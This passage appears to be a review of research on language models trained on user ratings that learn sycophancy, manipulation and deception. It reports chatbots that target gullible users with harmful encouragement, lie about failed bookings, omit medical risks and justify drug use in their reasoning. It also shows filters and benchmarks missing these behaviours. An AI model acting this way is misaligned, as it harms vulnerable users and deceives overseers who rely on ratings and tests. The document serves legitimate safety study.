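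The Meta audit provides weak evidence for this. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users comparing replies, and that dataset showed by far the strongest preference for agreement on false moral claims. HH-RLHF's workers were playing the part of a user, so they may not have believed what they wrote, and their preference was much weaker. But the datasets also differ in topics, raters, instructions and the models that produced the answers, any of which could explain the gap.

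In Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment, crowdworkers sometimes chose the persuasive endorsement of a mistaken belief even though they were not the users who held it, so the problem can arise without coupling. A direct test of the conjecture would have each prompt's writer and a stranger rate the same pairs of answers, then compare how often each prefers agreement when the writer is wrong.

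## Training experiments with simulated users

Preference data can't show what a system will learn to do for a reward. To find out, researchers have trained systems on simulated users.

### Simulated recommender systems

In one of the earlier simulations, described in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a toy recommender system whose choices could change what its simulated users liked and which of them came back. Whether the system exploited this depended on the training method. When an outer loop tuned the learner according to its results over time, the system improved its score partly by changing its users.

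Two later studies looked at changes in preferences more directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement had an incentive to make those tastes easier to satisfy. Penalising the recommenders for moving tastes outside a range the researchers considered safe could prevent this. In *User tampering in reinforcement learning recommender systems* (2023), Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system to recommend political content. It learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because polarised users clicked more reliably later.

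Williams and colleagues cite the last two studies as empirical evidence that systems learn to influence people for better feedback. In both studies, though, the researchers wrote the rules for how content changed the simulated users, much as Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers for Bob and his conspiracy theories. The simulations therefore show that ordinary algorithms can find a way to change people that gets better feedback, if one exists, but not how easily real people's opinions change.

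### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues moved the question to language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through safety training. Ordinary RLHF needs comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which a company that collects thumbs-up clicks doesn't have. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked as good or bad. Training went in rounds:

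1. The chatbot held 160 conversations, each from a different starting point.
2. A second language model, which had instructions about what the user wanted, predicted how the user would rate each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The ten conversations with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. The other 140 were dropped.
4. KTO made replies like the first ten more likely and replies like the last ten less likely. The updated chatbot then began the next round.

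Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 130,000 openings for these conversations, so no opening was repeated in training and the chatbot could not succeed by memorising them. The researchers trained the chatbot until its ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would presumably choose that one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded most of the harmful behaviour.

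### What the chatbot learned

In *therapy-talk*, a simulated user describes a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft, and the chatbot replies once. The user wants encouragement. In the overspending version, for example, the rating model is told that the user would like the chatbot to "affirm their decision to overspend". The chatbot learned to give such encouragement and sometimes practical help. One user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was considering taking medication from work to sell. The chatbot called this a temporary loan and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

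In *political-questions*, the chatbot has to infer the user's politics from the question, and users prefer answers that match their views. Llama often agreed with users even before training. After training, it also agreed with extreme views. For example, it praised Stalin's use of force to a user who asked whether violence is sometimes necessary.

In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, table or ticket, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users give low ratings when they hear about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on whether the user should go, or to keep asking for details as if it had not tried yet. Claiming success is deceptive inflation, like the assistant hiding its failures to file the café's tax return.

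In *action-advice*, the user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. Another model estimates from the conversation how likely the user is to go ahead. Users who go ahead report enjoying it and tend to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It told one transplant patient that missing a single dose of anti-rejection medication probably wouldn't make much difference.

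Llama's behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic before training, apart from the political agreement and some of the advice. It became harmful within a few rounds of training and then more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because Llama's safety training worked against many of the replies that users rated highest.

### Finding the gameable users

These first experiments treat every user as gameable. That is reasonable for bookings, where no user can see the error, but much less so for therapy, where many people would presumably reward a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore reran therapy-talk with a mix of gameable and other users. The chatbot learned to encourage harm among the gameable users even when they made up only 2% of users, and it continued to treat the others appropriately.

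Invented ratings show why this pays. Suppose gameable users rate honesty 3 and validation 9, while everyone else rates honesty 8 and validation 2:

| Policy | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Validates everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Validates only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Validating everyone would sharply lower the average rating, so a small minority of gameable users is protected as long as the chatbot treats all users alike. Once it can tell them apart, it earns the highest ratings by validating only the minority. The average then rises by only 0.12, which a developer could easily mistake for a slight improvement in tone.

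The chatbot also has to judge whether a user is gameable. If it assigns this a probability of q, validation earns 9q + 2(1 − q) on average and honesty earns 3q + 8(1 − q), so validation earns more only if q is above one half. When 2% of users are gameable, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise q above one half. When half are gameable, any cue that is more common among them is enough.

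In the 2% experiment, the chatbot had a strong cue to which users were gameable. It saw notes from earlier sessions, which described those users as gullible or overdependent on it and the others as independent. Williams and colleagues illustrated the effect by giving the trained chatbot two versions of a chef called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The versions differed only in these traits. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing up to the harm he was causing, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

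The researchers worried that the word "gullible" gave too much away, so they tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable:

- **Favourite colour:** The notes showed that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users faster than it had with gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that being told a user is gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.
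- **A clear difference in the first message:** Without any notes, the chatbot again learned faster than in the original version.
- **A subtle difference in the first message:** The chatbot struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- **No difference at the start:** The chatbot had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

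The last result shows that a chatbot can exploit someone without a stored profile of them. But this result and the 2% result don't together show that a chatbot will find a tiny minority from faint cues. By the ratings above, a signal that appears for 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others is worth acting on when half of users are gameable. That makes it 3.75 times as common among gameable users, but it would need to be 49 times as common if only 2% of users were gameable. Williams and colleagues also note that the rates would probably change with the proportion of gameable users. A long chat history could supply stronger evidence than two messages, so the risk presumably grows as assistants remember more about their users.

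### Mixing in safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to continue safety training alongside the training on user ratings, by mixing in examples from HH-RLHF or a similar public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, in each round. This reduced harm only slightly, even when these examples made up to 75% of the training data. One likely reason is that general examples of good conduct don't contradict the lesson that this particular kind of user rewards encouragement.

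The second, more direct safeguard was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before they entered the training data. Anyone who reads the pharmacist's conversation can see that a developer shouldn't train on it, whatever rating she gave. The researchers tried giving GPT-4o-mini a plain instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. In another version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid.

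Filtering often reduced harm but did not eliminate it, and no version of the filter was clearly best. In booking assistance, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it deceived users in another way by more often talking them out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. When the booking system failed, the original Llama mentioned a technical problem. After ordinary training on ratings, the chatbot invented dates and a price. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error.

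This is arguably worse for the user, who would eventually find out that a booking didn't exist but may never learn why the chatbot was doubtful about subtitles.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking-assistance and action-advice, it missed subtle nudges, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was an example of deception. Harmful conversations therefore remained in the training data. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway.

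That second failure is harder to fix. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues used, training only makes existing answers more or less likely according to their reward, but a neural network also generalises. If the most encouraging of the acceptable replies keep getting the best ratings, the chatbot may learn to be more encouraging in general and start giving replies that the filter would have rejected. A developer would then need to check both whether each training example is acceptable and in which direction the examples push the chatbot.

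In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each fix and the behaviour can return in a form that is harder to detect. He also said that every safeguard the researchers tried had failed, which is too strong, since filtering did reduce harm in therapy-talk. An audience member asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave them out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have some merit, because the chatbot's written reasoning sometimes named the trait that made a user vulnerable. However, it would not help with bookings, where every user is gameable.

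### Why standard tests missed the change

A developer might hope to catch such a chatbot with the usual tests before releasing it. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a toxicity test. One sycophancy test measures how a user's opinion affects answers to quiz questions, and the other measures how it affects feedback on a poem, argument or solution. The toxicity test asks the model to complete unfinished sentences. Lower scores are better on all three:

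| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

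The tests detected some problems when all therapy users were gameable, and in political-questions. But the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original Llama, and so did the one that talked people into harmful actions. The chatbot trained with safety data scored best of all, although it still encouraged harm in therapy-talk, so a developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

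The tests missed the change because quiz questions and half-finished sentences don't resemble a vulnerable person asking for permission. The chatbots behaved the same way in variants of a setting that they had not trained on, and sometimes in different settings. The one trained on action-advice, for instance, consistently lied about failed bookings. Williams and colleagues compare the targeted behaviour to a *backdoor*, hidden conduct that a particular cue sets off. An attacker usually plants a backdoor deliberately, but this behaviour came from the ratings.

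An obvious remedy is to test the chatbot on conversations like those in its training data and use another model to check for harm. This worked for therapy-talk and political-questions, where the harm was blatant, but was less reliable for the subtle nudges in the other two. It also requires access to the training conversations, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

### What the chatbot's written reasoning revealed

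Williams and colleagues then took a chatbot trained on therapy-talk, where 10% of users were gameable, and asked it to write out its reasoning before replying. They had not asked for this during training, so the ratings never rewarded any particular reasoning.

The chatbot occasionally wrote down plans to exploit people. In one example, it proposed to exploit a user's vulnerabilities and keep control over his life. Far more often, it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. A restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. The chatbot reasoned that it had a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful, and that the drug was the key to doing so. It also planned to leave out the negative consequences. When the researchers replaced his dependent character traits with more open-minded ones, it reasoned that it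 should help him stay clean.

They also tried to construct a case in which nobody could justify encouraging the user to take a drug. Thousands of doctors are certain that it will kill him painfully, and he has never wanted to take it. The chatbot usually concluded that the doctors were wrong. In one response, it misread the notes and claimed that he would die if he *didn't* take the drug. It advised against the drug in one of 20 attempts, the only time the researchers saw written reasoning stop it from encouraging harm. They call the chatbot's pattern of justifying harmful advice *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, after the human habit of arguing for what one already wants to do.

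Reading the chatbot's reasoning would have exposed the behaviour, since it contained explicit plans to justify drug use. But the reasoning was a poor guide to the cause, because the chatbot acted this way due to the ratings and wrote mostly about the user's wellbeing. Williams and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so they don't treat these passages as proof of intent.

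The instructions may also have shaped the results. The chatbot's reasoning was vague at first, so the researchers told it to keep asking itself why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation. A model told to find a deeper motive may well invent one, so the chatbot's rare mentions of control are hard to interpret. The contrast between users with different traits is more informative, because the instructions were the same for both.

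Writing out its reasoning also stopped the chatbot from making up details when a booking failed, but it still didn't mention the error. In one case, it reasoned that mentioning the error would not be helpful.

### Objections to the simulations

The most obvious objection is that the researchers built the outcome into the settings. In action-advice, everyone who follows the harmful advice enjoys it, and in booking-assistance, the booking system fails every time. The rating model in therapy-talk and action-advice is also told that the user hates replies that refuse to engage, which penalises a common response of safety-trained models. In booking-assistance, the chatbot is told that users won't know about an error unless it tells them, which a real assistant would have to work out for itself.

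Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it occurs. They also argue that the targeting result makes realism less important, because the behaviour could emerge even if only a small minority of real users gave feedback like this.

The reply is mostly convincing. The settings guaranteed that harmful replies would be rewarded, but not that a safety-trained model would find them by chance, learn them within a few rounds, or reserve them for the users who rewarded them. The argument from minorities is weaker because it also requires real gameable users to be as easy to identify as the simulated ones were.

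It is also unclear how well a language model can stand in for a user. In three of the four settings, the rating model was the same Llama that the researchers were training, so the chatbot may partly have learned what appeals to Llama. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, are fairly optimistic about simulated users, citing research in which language models reproduced aspects of human thinking. But a model that is a good guide to people in general could still be a poor guide to somebody in a crisis. Williams and colleagues considered an experiment with real users too costly and ethically difficult. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' ratings had similar effects on real people at lower stakes.

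A third doubt is that the conversations that counted lasted only one or two turns in all four settings, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow influence of the kind that makes Bob a believer. The researchers tried training over up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. That prediction is plausible, but the null result is weak evidence either way. The results from short conversations do confirm the theoretical point that a short horizon is no protection when harmful replies earn good ratings immediately.

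Therapy users already wanted encouragement and booking users already disliked errors, so the chatbot did not need to change what anybody wanted. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour *feedback gaming*, and keep *feedback tampering* for deeper and longer-lasting influence.

### Larger models and other training methods

The original chatbot was small even by 2024 standards. Williams and colleagues repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in those too. They spent less effort tuning these runs, so they regard the results as a lower bound.

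Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found a more complicated relationship with size. They trained 11 chat models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on versions of therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions in which half of the users were gameable. For each model they measured the *exploitation gap*, or how much more harmfully it treated gameable users than others. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by this gap matched their ranking by size, on a scale from −1 to 1:

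| Setting | Correlation between size and exploitation gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | −0.84 |
| Action-advice | 0.81 |
| Political-questions | 0.72 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk and more in the other two settings. Several of the larger chat models showed little or no exploitation in therapy-talk, although users would have rewarded it. They earned high ratings in safer ways instead.

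The reversal is odd because therapy-talk and action-advice both involve people who are considering something harmful. To explain it, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step. When they told the chatbot it was a therapist, larger models were no longer more exploitative. Adding notes about the user's vulnerability had inconsistent effects. The results came close to those in therapy-talk only when they also removed differences in writing style, so that gameable users no longer sounded as if they were seeking validation. They conclude that larger models respond more carefully to an explicit warning sign, such as a therapist's role or a note that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at detecting and exploiting a needy tone.

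If that is right, the original experiment may have understated the risk from larger models by including notes about which users were gullible, since real users seldom come with such a label. But this rests on only 11 models, from five families that differ in more than size.

The protection in therapy-talk seems to come from safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models that lacked it, and these exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. A model's behaviour at the start was a poor guide to how well the protection would last. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models began with a gap of zero in therapy-talk. The 4-billion-parameter version resisted for the first half of training, but then its gap rose sharply and ended above those of the two smallest versions.

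The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, comparing five replies to each prompt. Suppose one reply in 100 is harmful and users love it. Among 160 replies, one or two would be harmful, and they could easily be among the ten that KTO uses as good examples. With GRPO, only about one prompt in 20 would produce a harmful reply to reinforce. This could explain why larger models resisted becoming harmful in therapy-talk under GRPO, while every Gemma-2 model became more harmful under KTO. But the two studies also used different models, mixtures of users and amounts of training, so the comparison can't isolate the method's effect.

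Eshuijs and colleagues checked their harm scores by rating 150 replies themselves. The automated judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, though it was more lenient about therapy and advice. But when a second language model predicted the simulated users' satisfaction, its ratings agreed poorly with those used in training.

The simulated users also gave higher ratings to replies that asked them a question, in both therapy-talk and action-advice. Real users in *CharacterFlywheel* often didn't give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asked an early clarifying question. The settings are too different to compare directly, but real users may reward questions less than simulated ones do, which would make the simulations too optimistic.

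Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues examined did not predict which models would become exploitative. The exception was a sycophancy test from Perez and colleagues. Models that did better on it had much smaller exploitation gaps in action-advice, but the test predicted little in therapy-talk. So a sycophancy test may help predict exploitation when exploiting a user means guessing what they want to hear, even though such tests did not detect the change in the chatbots that Williams and colleagues had already trained.

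*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes a similar experiment that used a single round of KTO and looked for general dishonesty instead of targeting. The researchers varied the share of simulated users who gave biased feedback, then tested the models on DeceptionBench, which covers sycophancy, evasion and other forms of deception. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a share of nearly 40% was enough to reduce honesty substantially. That is far more than 2%, but the two figures measure different things. A small biased minority has little effect on a model that can't tell users apart, because the model has to please the average user, but a model that can tell them apart may exploit that minority and still do well on a general honesty test.

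## Experiments with human raters and users

Some experiments have tested whether training a system on human ratings makes its mistakes harder for people to spot, and others have tested whether people prefer answers that leave them worse off.

### Whether training makes mistakes harder to spot

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks with known answers. One task was to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for the choice. The other was to write a Python program to solve a given problem. People then judged whether the answer or program was correct.

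The reading task used 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming task used ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the work came from before or after training. The researchers had already dropped ten candidates for each task, for reasons such as carelessness or agreeing with whatever the model argued, so the remaining judges were fairly good.

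The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a third model, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

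| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved under any of these rewards. The last column covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

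The judges in the first row ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. After training, the model's arguments seem to have led them to reject more right answers as well as accept more wrong ones. If about half of the model's answers were right both before and after training, a rise of 6 points in approval and 15.6 points in errors means that acceptance of right answers fell by about 10 points.

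The judges tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used their full three minutes on the reading task with both versions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result was barely statistically significant.

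Both the trained reading model and its earlier version invented evidence, but judges found the trained model's more convincing. The trained model also argued consistently for its answer, while the earlier version sometimes defended one answer and then the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

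Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. The models' answers became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made the models misleading.

### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make the main criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, arguing that major bugs in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. Carroll also worked on the experiments in which chatbots learned to target gameable users.

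Chandna and colleagues had meant to build on the original work. When they reran the reading task, they noticed that the trained model chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then looked through the code and found several problems:

- The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. They had no way to check an answer, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.
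- The model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that about 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question.
- In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read.

A model in this position can rarely work out the right answer and isn't rewarded for finding it, so the easiest way to earn more reward is to argue better. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but showed the whole passage to both the model and the reward model. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with staying at about 50% in the original experiment.

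Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They said people can't check a long article in three minutes, so they used a reward model without the passage to imitate them. They added that common training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier studies it imitated had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

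Chandna and colleagues seem right that the original experiment didn't use the "standard RLHF pipeline" the paper describes, since a developer who discovered that the reward model couldn't see the text would fix it. They attribute the problem entirely to the missing information, but their own experiment doesn't establish this. When they gave the newer model shortened passages again, its accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling, so the older model or its prompts must have contributed to the original fall. They also counted training as harmful only if accuracy fell while reward rose. A model can stay at chance and still become more convincing, which only human judges could detect, and they didn't repeat the part of the study that used human judges.

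The original result holds in a narrower form. The judges accepted more wrong answers from the system after its training, even though they could consult the passage. So training with a reward model that can't check facts can lead a system to fool people who are able to check them, at least when they are in a hurry. This could happen in practice, because annotators often rate answers they don't have time to check, but the experiment didn't measure how often it does.

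This criticism applies less to the programming result. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the shortened texts accounted for most of it. However, the reward in that experiment came from two fixed tests, so the result isn't direct evidence about training on ratings. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how much ordinary training on annotators' ratings causes models to mislead people.

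### How often models side with the user

Wen's judges earned more for being right. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may also want to hear that they behaved well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta affirmed what a user had done or planned to do:

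| Prompts | Models affirmed the user | Humans affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 47% | No comparison given |

According to the paper's abstract, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and news outlets including The Decoder repeated this wording. It should read 49 percentage points. The paper's chart gives each model's difference from the human figure, and these differences average 48 points for advice and 51 for the Reddit posts. The overall figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, where the 47 is measured from zero. It can't be a relative increase, because the human figure for the Reddit posts is 0%, and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. For advice, the rise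 from 39% for humans to 87% for AI is a relative increase of more than 120%.

The percentages also leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the user's action. For the harmful statements, the median number of replies counted was 1,432 out of 6,560. A typical model therefore explicitly endorsed about one in ten of these statements, which is far less than half but still troubling.

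The figure for Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community's verdict went against the writer. Any disagreement with that verdict therefore counts as sycophancy, even if a reasonable friend might share it. Cheng and colleagues report similar results with paid crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline. Meng, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, accepted the experimental findings but raised questions about method and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues conceded in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

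### Talking about a conflict with an affirming chatbot

The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma adapted from Reddit, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an affirming or disapproving chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards they rated themselves and the chatbot. These are the estimated effects of an affirming response, compared with a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7:

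| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
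| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, participants who got affirming responses were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make changes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. The effects on participants' judgement of the conflict were much the same whether the response sounded warm or mechanical, and whether they thought it came from a person or an AI, even though they trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI.

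The effects were smallest in the live chats, which were also the most realistic test. The imagined dilemmas came with a verdict from the Reddit community, but nobody knew who had really been at fault in the conflicts people discussed in the live chats. Some of these people had presumably behaved well, and a chatbot that talked them into apologising gave them bad advice. So the live chats show that affirmation changes what people intend to do, but they can't show that it was always the worse advice.

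Cheng and colleagues also did not include a neutral chatbot, because they found that people often took neutral responses as approval. They instead compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, which leaves open whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing.

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's point of view. The team included two of the researchers behind the *Science* paper.

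This comparison measured different outcomes from those in the *Science* paper, and it would have hidden an effect if participants took the neutral replies as approval. Still, the result makes it more likely that part of the difference in the *Science* paper came from the disapproving chatbot.

### What users' ratings would reward

The ratings in the live chats resemble those a company might collect, because participants gave them right after the conversation, before they had a chance to make up with anyone. A company that compared the two chatbots on these ratings would keep the affirming one, because its quality ratings were about half a point higher. The company would not learn from the ratings that fewer people planned to apologise after talking to it.

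Ibrahim and colleagues tested the preference more directly by having 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then choose which one they wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 273 people (54.6%), and the paper's test statistic implies that the other two were chosen by 125 and 102. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, people would choose the sycophantic chatbot over either of the others about 70% of the time. That is a stronger preference than the 59% in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, though those datasets cover many kinds of requests and these conversations were about personal advice. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

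None of these experiments trained a system on the ratings, so they can't show that ratings made the 11 models sycophantic, or that training on these participants' choices would make a model more so. Cheng and colleagues measured what participants intended to do after reading one response or having one short conversation, but not whether they later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

People may also object to criticism more than they enjoy extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared OpenAI's unmodified GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

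The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day week, with one of the four versions. Another 198 people used one for feedback on two emails they had written. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the unmodified model. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the unmodified model.

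On this evidence, ratings would push an objective assistant towards the level of agreement the model already had, but not clearly beyond it. Each version had only about 50 users per task, so the experiment could easily have missed a small preference for extra flattery. In Shapira and colleagues' model, even a small preference can have a large effect when optimisation is strong.

Naveed and Fain also found little sign of harm. People changed their opinions about as often with every version, although those who talked to the objective one were more likely to lose some confidence in their views. An AI model graded the final emails, and their quality didn't differ significantly either. The harm may depend on the task, since an email to a landlord about noisy neighbours offers less scope for it than a technical problem or a political conversation. They cite one experiment in which sycophantic help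 kept people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical problem, and another in which sycophantic political conversations left people with more extreme and more certain views.

### Whether people notice

Users' ratings would discourage flattery if users could recognise it and marked it down. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 9.5% raised serious concerns, for instance that constant validation could encourage harmful thoughts or bad decisions, and 1.3% mentioned a loss of trust. But about 10% were positive, and some users credited ChatGPT's validation with improving their mental health. People who post about sycophancy have presumably already noticed it, so these figures can't show how many users would notice it.

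How people react to a chatbot that agrees with them seems to depend on its tone. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment that varied whether a chatbot changed its position to match the user's and whether it was warm and complimentary. Adopting the user's view made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made a neutral one seem more authentic and raised trust. Similarly, in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirmation did less to raise trust in a response's integrity when the response was warm and humanlike.

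People may therefore fail to notice the more effective kind. Stanford University (2026), where several of Cheng's team work, reports that the models seldom told users outright that they were right and usually used neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants in the experiments often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the experiment that varied the stated source, those who saw the adviser as more objective were more influenced by its affirmation.

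If this holds generally, user ratings would discourage gushing compliments but reward agreement that sounds impartial. A developer could then see fewer complaints about flattery even though the assistant endorsed bad decisions as often as before. This shift would resemble that of the filtered booking assistant, which stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of them.

### Weeks of use

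One conversation may have little effect on someone who also hears other opinions, and the effect could fade as the novelty wears off. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks by randomly assigning 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

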